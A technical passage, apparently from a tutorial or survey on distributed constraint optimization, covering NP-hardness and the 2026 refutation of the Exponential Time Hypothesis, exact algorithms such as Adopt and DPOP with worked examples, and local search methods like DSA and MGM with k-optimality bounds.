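This doesn't contradict the proof, because NP-hardness measures running time against the length of the input, and a load of $10^{50}$ takes only 51 digits to write. With loads that large, the list of totals can double in length with each added household. Electricity meter readings have far fewer digits, so this difficulty rarely matters for real households.

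The number of time slots matters much more. If every plan uses the same total amount of electricity, the load in the last hour follows from the loads in the others. With three hours, the program therefore has to track two loads at once, which could mean $10^{10}$ combinations for the thousand households. There could be $10^{15}$ with four hours, and far more with the 24 hours of a full day.

Finding an exact optimum is still hard with small loads if the number of slots can grow. 3-Partition is the problem of deciding whether $3m$ numbers can be divided into $m$ groups of three with equal sums, and it is NP-complete even if the numbers are small. It becomes a scheduling problem if each number is a household's load, the households have $m$ hours to choose from, and the target for each hour is the required sum. 3-Partition requires every number to be strictly between a quarter and a half of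 that sum, so an hour that meets its target must contain exactly three households. The grid cost can then reach zero only if the division exists.

### What NP-hardness says about a typical problem

NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that most instances are hard. Even when the general problem is NP-hard, five households can find their optimum by checking 32 joint choices by hand. NP-hardness also doesn't distinguish between problems whose search spaces differ greatly in size. Greilhuber and colleagues point out that colouring a graph with 3 colours and colouring it with 100 are both NP-hard, although the search spaces for $k$ nodes are $3^k$ and $100^k$.

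A good answer may still be easy to find. Suppose the households choose in turn, and each takes the hour with less load so far. The final gap between the two hours can never exceed the largest single load. For a thousand households with loads of up to 100 units, the gap is at most 100 units, while the total load may be around 50,000. This rule can still miss the optimum. If the five households choose in order from A to E, then A, C and E take the earlier hour and B and D the later. The loads are 7 and 5, a gap of 2, when a gap of 0 is possible. In general, the difficult part is finding the last small improvement, or proving that there isn't one.

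How much an exact optimum matters depends on the application. The difference between 7 and 6 units is crucial if the cable fails above 6.5, but an exact optimum may not be worth much extra computation if the grid operator only wants a flatter evening peak.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-hardness separates polynomial time from everything slower. To estimate how much slower an algorithm must be, researchers relied for years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. A stronger version, SETH, holds that the best possible time gets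 arbitrarily close to $2^n$ as the clauses get longer.

Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, with a machine-checked proof, and a second one followed in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

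steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute ETH, and SETH falls with it. Simpler proofs soon appeared, including an 18-page elementary one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported in late November.

For DCOPs, the main loss is a set of results about width, which showed that the usual dynamic programming was the best possible for many problems if SETH held. For example, colouring a graph with ten colours is a DCOP with ten values per variable, and one such result meant that nobody could improve $10^{tw}$ even to $9.99^{tw}$. SETH can no longer support that conclusion. However, Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, so there may still be no faster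 method.

Many of these results also have other support. Greilhuber and colleagues base their width bounds on weaker assumptions, which follow from a version of SETH that allows clauses of any length. Nobody had refuted that version when they wrote in November 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out algorithms whose exponent is a smaller power of the input length, such as $L^{0.99}$. The new exponent is not that small. Under the older hypothesis, many bounds that used ETH survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, finding the smallest number of colours for a graph of treewidth $k$ still can't be done in $2^{k^{0.99}}$ steps times a polynomial. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, recovers some further bounds from the assumption in the title, which implies that the time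 needed to find $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph can't be a function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed polynomial. There is still a case that width-based methods are close to optimal, but it is weaker than before, and after the events of October it seems unwise to treat any of these assumptions as settled.

The new algorithms speed up another problem only if it can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of a solution that has to be connected, for which a natural translation needs on the order of $n \log n$ variables, too many for the new bound to be useful. Fortnow's post lists Subset Sum, which includes balancing two hours as a special case, among the problems that gain nothing. The best algorithms for it still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For problems whose costs all involve pairs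 of variables, the algorithm in Gaspers's *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) takes $r^{7m/48 + o(m)}$ steps for $m$ pairs and $r$ values, and Gaspers knows of no faster algorithm that follows from the refutations.

Even for 3-SAT, the improvement has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. They found that the guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for any computer to store.

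The NP-hardness proof above doesn't rely on ETH, so it still holds. Whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (P versus NP) is still an open question. Existing DCOP algorithms also need as much time and memory as before. A table over 12 variables with ten values each still takes 8 TB.

### Sizing a given problem

A modeller can usually estimate the cost of an exact answer before running a solver:

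1. Remove duplicate plans, then multiply together the numbers of plans that the agents have left. If the result is below about a billion, a program can try every joint choice.
2. Draw the constraint graph, including the edges that come from costs or limits on a total. Find the largest group of agents who are all neighbours of each other. A group of $q$ agents forces the induced width to be at least $q - 1$, so if a table over $q - 1$ of them won't fit in memory, no order will help.
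3. Otherwise, estimate the width by repeatedly removing the variable with the fewest remaining neighbours and adding the missing edges. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, but this rule is quick, and the width it gives is one that an algorithm can actually use. At each removal, multiply the numbers of plans of the remaining neighbours and then multiply by 8 bytes. Compare the largest result with the memory of the smallest device that might have to hold the table, and with the speed of its connection.
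4. If the width is too large but the shared cost depends only on a total, count the possible totals. With two or three time slots and whole-number loads, the list may be short enough.
5. If none of this works, a search that discards bad partial choices early might still finish, but its running time depends on the actual costs. The modeller can time it on small versions of the problem and see how quickly the time grows, or settle for an incomplete algorithm.

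The number of edges gives a rough first check on treewidth. Gaspers proves that a graph with $m$ edges has treewidth at most $7m/48$, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to the number of nodes in large graphs. This bound is often much too high. For example, the 30 × 30 grid has 1,740 edges and a main term of about 254, but its treewidth is 30. A large value is therefore a reason to carry out the third step rather than give up. However, random networks do tend to have high treewidth. Dias and Lima note that it grows in proportion to the number of nodes once the network is dense enough to have one giant connected part, which takes an average of only slightly more than one neighbour per node.

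Suppose 40 households, each with ten plans, are connected to five transformers, eight households to each, and the only shared cost is the squared deviation at each transformer. There are $10^{40}$ joint choices, but the largest group of mutual neighbours has eight members, so the width is 7 and the largest table takes 80 MB. The width stays at 7 if one household in each group also shares a cost with a household in the next group. Adding a squared cost on the load of the whole district raises the width to 39, and the first table would then need $8 \times 10^{39}$ bytes.

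## Computing an exact optimum and what it costs

Complete algorithms for DCOPs fall into two families. Search algorithms build a joint choice one agent at a time and abandon it once it can no longer beat the best one found. Dynamic programming, which DCOP researchers usually call inference, removes agents one at a time and replaces each with a cost table, as in the previous section. Search sends small messages but may need exponentially many, while dynamic programming sends few messages, but these can be enormous.

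A four-agent problem from the paper in which Modi and colleagues introduced Adopt is small enough to solve by hand with both. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The constraint graph is the one from the previous section, with agents 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle and agent 4 connected only to agent 2. All four pairs of neighbours have the same cost table:

| Choices of the pair | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 |
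| 0 and 1, in either order | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 |

The optimum is for every agent to choose 1, at a cost of 0. If every agent chooses 0, the cost is 4, and no agent can lower it by changing only its own choice.

### Branch and bound

Synchronous branch and bound puts the agents in a fixed order. The first agent picks a value and passes it to the second, which adds its own value and the cost so far, and so on down the line. When the last agent completes a joint choice, the cost of that choice becomes the upper bound, because the optimum can't cost more. From then on, when the partial cost reaches the upper bound, the agent tries its next value. If it has none left, it hands the search back to the agent before it. Abandoning a partial choice at that point is safe because costs are never negative, so later agents can't lower the total.

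Suppose the four agents try 0 before 1. They first complete (0, 0, 0, 0), which has a cost of 4. If agent 2 then switches to 1 while agent 1 stays at 0, the cost among the first three agents is at least 4 whatever agent 3 chooses, so the search abandons that branch before reaching agent 4. Later, agent 1 switches to 1 and the search reaches (1, 1, 1, 1). By the end, agent 4 has evaluated four of the 16 joint choices and the agents have sent 16 messages. Only one agent works at a time, and agent 3 has to send messages to agent 4 although they aren't neighbours.

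Asynchronous forward bounding (AFB) discards partial choices earlier. An agent that has just chosen sends the partial choice to every agent still waiting, and each replies with the lowest cost it could have with the agents that have already chosen. If agents 1 and 2 choose 1 and 0, at a cost of 2, agent 3 replies that it will add at least 2 and agent 4 at least 1. The total of 5 is above the upper bound of 4, so agent 2 can try another value immediately. A later algorithm, ConcFB, runs several of these searches concurrently, one for each value of the first agent.

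These methods work poorly when most of the cost appears late. Without discomfort costs, the minimum for the five households is 42, using the pairwise tables. Suppose the households have already found a joint choice with this cost and are checking the rest in order from A to E. Every joint choice that separates A and B costs at least 44 in total, but the partial cost after D has chosen is only 24 or 32. Branch and bound therefore can't reject any of these choices until E's turn, and forward bounding rejects them only one household sooner.

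### Adopt

Adopt lets all the agents work at once. It arranges them in a tree, which a depth-first search can build. The search starts at one agent, the root. Each agent passes control to a neighbour that isn't in the tree yet, which becomes its child, or back to its parent if all its neighbours are already in the tree. In this tree, often called a pseudo-tree, any two neighbours lie on the same path down from the root, so agents in different branches share no cost functions. In the example, agent 1 is the root, agent 2 is its child, and agents 3 and 4 are the children of agent 2. Once agents 1 and 2 have chosen, agents 3 and 4 can work independently.

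The agents send three kinds of message:

- Value messages go down the tree. An agent tells the neighbours below it what it has chosen.
- Cost messages go from child to parent. They give a lower and an upper bound on the cost of the child's part of the tree, and list the choices higher up on which those bounds depend.
- Threshold messages go from parent to child and set an allowance for the cost of the child's part of the tree.

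An agent computes a lower bound for each of its values by adding its costs with the neighbours above it to the lower bounds its children have reported, counting zero for any child that hasn't reported yet. If the lower bound for its current value exceeds its allowance, the agent switches to the value with the smallest lower bound, without waiting for proof that the old value was worse.

In the example, every agent starts at 0. Agent 2 reports that its part of the tree costs at least 1 if agent 1 stays at 0. Agent 1 has no report about the value 1, so its lower bound for 1 is still 0, and it switches to 1. Agent 2 switches too, and agents 3 and 4 then find that they can choose 1 at no cost. They report 0 as both their lower and upper bounds, and agent 2 passes the same bounds to agent 1. Because the two bounds are now equal, the agents can stop without establishing that agent 1's best cost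 with 0 was 4.

Because agents switch so readily, they often have to return to partial choices they have abandoned. Remembering all of these in detail would take exponential memory, so an agent instead keeps a lower bound for each value. When it returns to a value, it divides that bound among its children as allowances, and a child doesn't switch while its own lower bound stays within its allowance. The parent no longer knows how much each child contributed to the bound, so it guesses the split and then corrects it. In an example from Modi and colleagues, an agent has an allowance of 11 and a cost of 1 itself, so it gives its two children 5 each. When one child reports that it needs at least 6, the parent changes the allowances to 6 and 4.

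The same mechanism lets the agents stop early. If a user accepts an error of $b$, the root sets its allowance $b$ above its lower bound, and the agents stop once they have a joint choice whose cost is within that allowance. With $b = 4$, the four agents could stop at their starting choice, which costs 4 more than the optimum.

Modi and colleagues tested Adopt on graph colouring with three colours. They measured run time in cycles, where one cycle is every agent reading its incoming messages and sending its replies. With 14 agents and twice as many edges as agents, Adopt needed about a hundredth as many cycles as synchronous branch and bound. They also built a version that used lower bounds in a similar way but let only one agent act at a time. Adopt was 7 times as fast as this version with 25 agents and 8 times as fast with 40, so parallel work explains only part of the improvement. With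 three edges per agent, Adopt was only about twice as fast as the one-at-a-time version. Allowing an error saved much more on these denser graphs. With 18 agents and $b = 5$, Adopt finished in under 200 cycles, while guaranteeing an optimum took about 35 times as many. The answers were usually better than the guarantee. With $b = 3$, Adopt found the optimum in about 90% of the problems and missed it by 1 in the others.

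### Dynamic programming with DPOP

DPOP, the method of Petcu and Faltings, also starts by building a depth-first tree. In the second phase, agents send cost tables up the tree, starting from the bottom. Each agent's table covers the agents above it that share a cost function with it or with any agent below it. For every combination of those higher agents' values, the agent finds its own best value and records the resulting cost.

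Agent 4 is a neighbour of agent 2 only. If agent 2 chooses 0, agent 4's best reply is 0, at a cost of 1. If agent 2 chooses 1, its best reply is 1, at a cost of 0. It sends agent 2 these two costs. Agent 3 has to consider both agent 1 and agent 2:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost if agent 3 chooses 0 | Cost if agent 3 chooses 1 | Agent 3 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
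| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

Agent 2 adds both tables to its own cost with agent 1:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost between 1 and 2 | From agent 3 | From agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It then keeps the better total for each of agent 1's values and sends agent 1 a table with two entries, 4 if agent 1 chooses 0 and 0 if it chooses 1.

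In the third phase, choices travel down the tree. Agent 1 chooses 1 and sends that choice to agent 2, which looks up its best reply, also 1. Agent 2 sends both choices to agent 3 and only its own to agent 4, and they look up their best replies. After the tree is built, the run takes three messages up, containing eight costs in total, and three messages down. Different costs would change the entries but not the number or size of the messages, whereas the length of a search depends heavily on the costs.

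The shape of the tree affects the two families differently. Petcu and Faltings give the example of 100 agents in a ring. A depth-first tree turns the ring into a single path, with one extra edge from the bottom back to the top. Search may have to try combinations of all 100 agents' values, but no table in DPOP covers more than two agents. A long path still slows DPOP, because each agent has to wait for the one below it. Rashik, Mamun-or-Rashid and Rahman (2019) observe in *Speeding Up Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure with Cross Edge Consistency* that depth-first trees often come out like chains, which greatly impairs DPOP's performance.

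When the constraint graph is complete, as with the five households, the tree is always a chain. If A is at the top and E at the bottom, E sends 16 costs, D sends 8, C sends 4 and B sends 2. Together they send 30 costs for a problem with only 32 joint choices.

### The costs side by side

Fioretto and colleagues compare the worst-case complexity of the main algorithms. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents (with one variable each), $d$ is the largest number of values a variable can take, $l$ is the largest number of neighbours an agent has, and $w$ is the induced width of the tree. OptAPO is a partly centralised method, described below.

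| Algorithm | Time | Memory per agent | Number of messages | Largest message | Neighbours only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous branch and bound, AFB, ConcFB | $d^n$ | $n$ | $d^n$ | $n$ | No |
| Adopt | $d^n$ | $n + ld$ | $d^n$ | $n$ | Yes |
| DPOP | $d^w$ | $d^w$ | $n$ | $d^w$ | Yes |
| OptAPO | $d^n$ | $nd$ | $d^n$ | $d + n$ | No |

These figures are rough guides. The survey's text gives OptAPO's memory as $nd$, but its summary table has $ld$. A DPOP agent tries each of its own values for every entry it sends, so it may have to compute $d$ times as many sums as the table implies. Adopt's exponent is really the depth of the tree, as *M-DPOP* points out, and equals $n$ only if the tree is a chain. Worst-case figures also don't show large differences in practice, such as the hundredfold gap between Adopt and synchronous branch and bound with 14 agents.

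### Using less memory

Several variants of DPOP keep each message small by sending more of them. Petcu (2007) describes a number of these variants in *A Class of Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, including MB-DPOP, which limits every table to $k$ agents. In parts of the tree that need larger tables, MB-DPOP fixes the values of some agents, computes the smaller tables that remain, and repeats this for every combination of those agents' values. With $k = 1$, it must fix agent 1's value in the four-agent problem. Agent 3 sends the costs 2 and 2 for when agent 1 chooses 0, and later sends 2 and 0 for when agent 1 chooses 1.

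This solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the traffic. The 8 TB table from the previous section covers 12 agents with ten values each. Fixing the values of six agents replaces it with a million tables of 8 MB each, so sending everything still takes about a week.

Much of the repetition in MB-DPOP is avoidable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *RMB-DPOP*, note that MB-DPOP makes each branch repeat its work for every combination of the fixed agents' values, even for agents that have nothing to do with that branch. In their 14-agent example, MB-DPOP fixes at least six agents. With three values each, this means 729 rounds for every agent. RMB-DPOP selects which agents to fix more carefully and has each branch go through only the combinations that affect it, so one branch needs at most 81 rounds and the other 9. It also reuses earlier results when the relevant values haven't changed.

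Two other variants use the costs to reduce the number of table entries sent. In O-DPOP, a parent asks its children for one entry at a time, starting with the best, and stops when it has enough. H-DPOP leaves out forbidden combinations. For example, if eight radio transmitters must all use different channels out of ten, a full table over them has 100 million entries, but only about 1.8 million are allowed.

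Search and dynamic programming can also work together. *HS-CAI* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses small tables to give a search better lower bounds. Suppose agent 3 may send a table over agent 2 alone. For each of agent 2's two values, it can assume the value of agent 1 that gives the lower cost, which produces lower bounds of 2 and 0. If the search has already set agent 1 to 0, agent 3 can use that value to raise the second bound from 0 to 2. HS-CAI recomputes its tables this way only for values that have stayed the same for a while, because a table for a value that soon changes would be wasted.

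### Letting one agent solve part of the problem

In OptAPO, some agents act as mediators. When an agent finds a conflict with its neighbours, the highest-priority agent among them collects the costs of the agents involved and solves their part of the problem itself with branch and bound. If its solution conflicts with agents outside the group, the mediator brings them in and tries again. In the worst case, it solves the whole problem.

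OptAPO has outperformed Adopt on simple combinatorial problems, according to Fioretto and colleagues, but several mediators may solve overlapping parts of a problem and duplicate work, especially when the problem is dense. The original version could also miss the optimum because its mediators could interfere with one another. Grinshpoun and Meisels published a corrected version in 2008.

The mediator has to see the other agents' costs. The five households are all neighbours of one another, so one household could end up knowing everyone's loads and discomfort costs. *M-DPOP* questions whether self-interested agents would agree to reveal this information to other agents, of which there may be many. PC-DPOP limits the exposure by centralising only the parts of the problem whose tables would be too large and using ordinary DPOP elsewhere. In a complete graph with many agents, though, those parts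 would still make up nearly the whole problem.

### The sizes that exact methods have reached

In 2008, the largest Adopt experiments that the *M-DPOP* researchers knew of had around 20 agents and 40 variables. This figure seems slightly too low. Modi and colleagues had already solved colouring problems with 40 agents in 2003, and two of the *M-DPOP* researchers had themselves cited an Adopt experiment with 33 agents and 47 variables in 2005. Even so, DPOP had gone far beyond these sizes:

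| Year | Algorithm | Problem | Size solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Adopt | Graph colouring, two edges per agent | 40 agents, 3 values |
| 2004 | Adopt variants | Meeting scheduling | 33 agents, 47 variables |
| 2005 | DPOP | Meeting scheduling | 200 agents, 270 variables, 8 values |
| 2020 | MB-DPOP | Random, 20% of pairs are neighbours | 30 agents, 3 values |

The 2005 DPOP result covers a larger problem than the 2020 one because its meetings were loosely connected. Petcu and Faltings generated them for an organisation with a tree of departments, which gave 341 constraints for 270 variables. The largest message had about 262,000 entries, or $8^6$, so it covered six variables. Doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 didn't make this message larger. A random problem with 30 agents, where 20% of the pairs are neighbours, has about three constraints per agent, and the width rises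 quickly as agents are added.

*RMB-DPOP* reports 2020 experiments that gave each algorithm 30 minutes on a workstation with 32 GB of memory. DPOP and PT-FB, a tree-based search algorithm with forward bounding, both stopped at 22 agents. MB-DPOP reached 26 agents with tables limited to three agents and 30 with a limit of nine. RMB-DPOP with a limit of nine solved still larger problems in a test that went up to 34 agents. On the denser problems in *HS-CAI*, where 60% of pairs are neighbours, neither DPOP nor MB-DPOP got past 20 agents.

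To make the comparison fair, the researchers limited DPOP's tables to nine agents as well. With three values per agent, such a table has 19,683 entries and takes about 160 kB, while the workstation could have held a table over 19 agents. The experiment therefore shows how DPOP performs on small devices, and DPOP would probably have solved larger problems if it had used all the workstation's memory.

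The search result is also less impressive than it looks. Twenty-two agents with three values each have about 31 billion joint choices, which a central program would check in half a minute at a billion per second. Real message passing would be even slower than the simulation.

For larger problems, researchers generally give up the guarantee of an optimal solution. *GDBA Revisited* tests local search on random problems with 120 agents and ten values each, including some where 60% of agent pairs are neighbours. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* proves that a planner who knew the future could combine the whole sequence of scheduling problems into one DCOP and solve it exactly. The paper still uses an incomplete solver for large instances of this combined problem, because an exponential search would take too long.

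### Choosing a family and knowing when to stop

Building the tree first makes sense because it takes little computation and both Adopt and DPOP need the tree. The agents can then use it to calculate the size of the largest table. If that table fits in memory and the network can carry it in the time available, DPOP is usually the better choice. Fioretto and colleagues recommend DPOP when a few large messages are faster to send than many small ones, and on devices with little memory if the width is small.

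If the largest table is only slightly too big, MB-DPOP or RMB-DPOP may still work. The number of rounds they need is easy to estimate, because each extra agent with a fixed value multiplies it by the number of values that agent can take. If the table is far too big, search is the remaining exact option. Fioretto and colleagues recommend ConcFB if any agent can contact any other, and a descendant of Adopt such as BnB-ADOPT if agents can only contact their neighbours. They prefer OptAPO to both when partial centralisation is acceptable. But agents willing to show a mediator their costs may also be willing to send them to a central solver, which is simpler.

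DPOP's table sizes are known before any agent sends a cost, so it is easy to tell in advance if a run won't finish. Checking is important because DPOP produces no joint choice if it runs out of memory partway through.

It is harder to tell in advance how long a search will take. It will probably be slow if the tree is nearly as deep as the number of agents, or if most partial choices in a branch and bound run reach the last agent. If tests on small versions of the problem show that each extra agent multiplies the number of messages by 1.5, ten more agents will multiply it by about 58. During an Adopt run, the root's two bounds show how much progress the agents have made. If the lower bound is stuck at 95 and the upper bound at 100, the agents may need days to close the gap, but they can already stop with a joint choice that costs at most 5 more than the optimum.

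## Improving a joint choice by local moves

When the agents cannot compute an exact answer, they can start from any joint choice and try to improve it. In each round of a local search, every agent tells its neighbours its current value, works out which of its own values would have the lowest cost if nobody else moved (its best response), and decides whether to switch. According to Fioretto and colleagues, an agent with $l$ neighbours and $d$ values does work proportional to $l \times d$ per round and stores only its neighbours' current values. For a household with ten plans and 999 neighbours, that is about 10,000 additions per round, whereas its first table in DPOP would have $10^{999}$ entries.

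### When everyone moves at once

Suppose all five households start in the earlier hour, so the loads are 12 and 0 and the grid cost is 72. A or B could cut the cost to 18 by moving alone, and C, D or E could cut it to 32, so the later hour is everyone's best response. If they all switch at once, the loads become 0 and 12 and the cost is still 72. They all switch back in the next round, and the cycle repeats forever. Chapman, Rogers and Jennings call this "thrashing" in *Benchmarking Hybrid Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimisation Games*.

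The Distributed Stochastic Algorithm (DSA) avoids the endless loop by making agents move at random times. An agent that can improve by switching does so with probability $p$ and otherwise waits for the next round. With $p = 0.5$, all 32 joint choices are equally likely after the first round, and their average cost is 15.

The right $p$ depends on how many neighbours an agent has. If 1,000 households have one unit each, with 510 in the earlier hour and 490 in the later, each of the 510 sees that moving would help. With $p = 0.5$, about 255 of them move, and the cost rises from 200 to about 120,000. With $p = 0.02$, about ten move and the loads balance. Once $p$ passes a critical level, DSA's solutions can go abruptly from nearly optimal to worse than random.

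In MGM (Maximum Gain Message), agents compare gains before anyone moves. Each agent tells its neighbours how much it could lower its own costs, and it switches only if its gain is larger than all of theirs. A fixed order of the agents breaks ties. The five households are all neighbours, so only one of them can move in each round:

| Round | Earlier hour | Later hour | Grid cost | Largest gain available |
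|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E (12) | nobody (0) | 72 | 54, by A or B |
| 1 | B, C, D, E (9) | A (3) | 18 | 18, by B |
| 2 | C, D, E (6) | A, B (6) | 0 | none |

Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe (2004) prove in *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination* that MGM lowers the global cost in every round until no agent can improve alone. Two neighbours never move in the same round, so each agent that moves gets exactly the gain it calculated, and the global cost falls by the sum of these gains. With DSA, the global cost can rise as well as fall.

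MGM's safety makes it slower than DSA. Each round of MGM needs two exchanges of messages, one for values and one for gains, while DSA needs one. In a sparse graph, many agents can move in the same round because they aren't neighbours. But if a cost depends on the total across all agents, they are all neighbours, and MGM lets only one move per round. If 1,000 households with one unit each all start in the same hour, MGM needs 500 rounds and about a billion messages to balance them across two hours. DSA with $p = 0.5$ gets close to balance in one round, although $p$ then has to fall sharply.

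MGM also relies on honest reports. Suppose household A wants to stay in the earlier hour and always reports a gain of zero. B moves first, then C, and the loads end up at 7 and 5. A keeps its preferred hour, and the grid cost is 2 instead of 0.

### When no single move helps

The loads of 7 and 5 are an example of the other way local search fails. One hour has loads of 3, 2 and 2, the other has 3 and 2, and the cost is 2. Moving a load of 2 out of the fuller hour only reverses the imbalance, and every other single move makes it worse. Either hour can be the fuller one, with either load of 3 and any two of the three loads of 2, so 12 of the 32 joint choices are stuck like this.

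MGM finishes at a cost of 2 from 18 of the 32 possible starting points. Twelve of these are the stuck choices themselves. In the other six, loads of 3, 3, 2 and 2 share one hour and the last load of 2 is alone in the other. MGM makes the move with the largest gain, which is to move a 3, and this leaves hourly totals of 7 and 5. Moving two of the 2s instead, one after the other, would have given 6 and 6.

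DSA does worse here. If all five households start in the earlier hour and $p = 0.5$, they finish at a cost of 0 only 17% of the time. A very small $p$ raises this to about 20%. Whether DSA's randomness lets it escape from local minima, as Fioretto and colleagues say, depends on the version. In the version that Pearce and colleagues describe, an agent moves only if it gains, so no agent moves once they reach a local minimum.

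A variant called DSA-C also allows moves that leave the cost unchanged. If A, C and D are in the fuller hour, either C or D can move alone without affecting the cost. Sometimes both move in the same round, which raises the cost to 18. If B then moves alone, the cost falls to 0. When all the agents start in one hour and $p = 0.5$, DSA-C takes 33 rounds on average to reach a cost of 0. Drawing joint choices at random would take 16 tries, but random draws quickly become impractical as the number of agents grows.

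A more direct solution is to let two agents move together. If A's load of 3 in the fuller hour swaps with E's load of 2 in the other, both hours carry 6. A's move alone would raise the cost by 6 and E's alone would raise it by 16, but together they lower it by 2.

MGM-2 searches for moves that two neighbouring agents make together. In each round, every agent randomly becomes an offerer or a receiver. An offerer proposes a joint move to one of its neighbours, and a receiver accepts if the pair would gain more than the receiver could alone. In calculating their joint gain, the two agents must count their shared cost function only once. Pairs and single agents then compare gains with their neighbours, as in MGM, and move only if theirs is the largest. Pearce and colleagues also describe SCA-2, which skips this comparison. Its pairs move as soon as they agree, and the remaining agents move with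 probability $p$.

Pair moves also solve the wireless example from the first section. Access points 1 and 3 can swap channels to move from (c, a, b), which costs 20, to (b, a, c), which costs 10. Access points 1 and 2 can then swap to reach the optimum.

### How good a k-optimal choice has to be

A joint choice is $k$-optimal if no group of $k$ or fewer agents can lower the global cost by changing their values together. DSA and MGM search for 1-optimal choices, and MGM-2 searches for 2-optimal ones. If $k$ equals the number of agents, a $k$-optimal choice is a global optimum. In the example of the five households, 14 joint choices are 1-optimal (the 12 stuck ones and the two optima), but only the optima are 2-optimal.

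Pearce and Tambe (2007), in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, worked out how bad a $k$-optimal choice can be. They use rewards instead of costs. If $V(a)$ is the total reward of a $k$-optimal choice $a$ among $n$ agents, $V(a^*)$ is the best possible total, and no reward function covers more than $m$ variables, then

$$V(a) \;\geq\; \frac{\binom{n-m}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-m}{k}}\, V(a^*)$$

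When every function covers two variables, the fraction is $(k-1)/(2n-k-1)$.

The proof is easiest to follow with five agents and $k = 3$. Suppose $a$ differs from the optimum $a^*$ in all five values. There are ten ways to let exactly three agents switch to their optimal values, and none of the results can be better than $a$, because $a$ is 3-optimal. For any pair of agents that share a reward function, both have switched in three of the results, so the pair earns what it would in $a^*$. In one result neither has switched, so the pair earns what it does in $a$. In the other six, the pair earns at least zero. Summing the rewards of all pairs over the ten results gives $10\,V(a) \geq 3\,V(a^*) + V(a)$, so the total reward of $a$ is at least a third of the best possible.

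The bound needs three assumptions:

- Rewards can't be negative. A modeller can usually arrange this by adding a constant to each function.
- No combination is forbidden, because no constant can turn an infinite cost into a non-negative reward. The bound therefore says nothing about the wireless example.
- $k$ is at least $m$. With pairwise functions, a 1-optimal choice has no guarantee at all.

Because of the last assumption, the guarantee depends on how a modeller writes the grid cost. If the cost is written as a single function over all five households, $m = 5$ and there is no guarantee for any smaller $k$. If it is split into functions over pairs of households, $m = 2$. Unfairness measured as a standard deviation can't be split this way, so if the agents also minimise unfairness, the bound doesn't apply unless $k = n$.

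The bound is usually weak even when it applies. The pairwise grid cost converts into a reward of 72 minus that cost. For five agents and $k = 2$, the guaranteed fraction is 1/7, which only limits the grid cost to about 62, while every 2-optimal choice actually has a cost of 0.

Knowing the graph helps. Pearce and Tambe prove a bound of $(k-1)/(k+1)$ for a ring of agents, and $(k-1)/(n-1)$ for a star, where one central agent is everybody else's only neighbour. For 100 agents, the guaranteed shares of the best reward are:

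| Graph | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any graph | 0.5% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Star | 1% | 2% | 9.1% |
| Ring | 33% | 50% | 82% |

The guarantee for a ring doesn't get worse as agents are added. To guarantee half the best reward on every graph of 100 agents, $k$ would have to be 67. Pearce and Tambe construct problems that exactly meet the general bound, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the problem. *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms* (Bowring, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) later gave new bounds that use prior knowledge of the rewards.

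Another useful measure is the share of all joint choices that a $k$-optimal one must equal or beat, which Pearce and Tambe suggest using to decide whether to keep searching. With five agents and two values each, a 3-optimal choice is at least as good as every choice that differs from it in three or fewer values, which is 26 of the 32. If the agents form a chain, the number rises to 29, because some sets of four agents split into smaller groups that don't affect each other. A 7-optimal choice among ten agents on a complete graph and a 3-optimal one on a ring of ten both guarantee half the best reward. The 7-optimal choice is at least as good as 94.5% of all joint choices and the 3-optimal one only 69%, so a better answer is probably easier to find on the ring.

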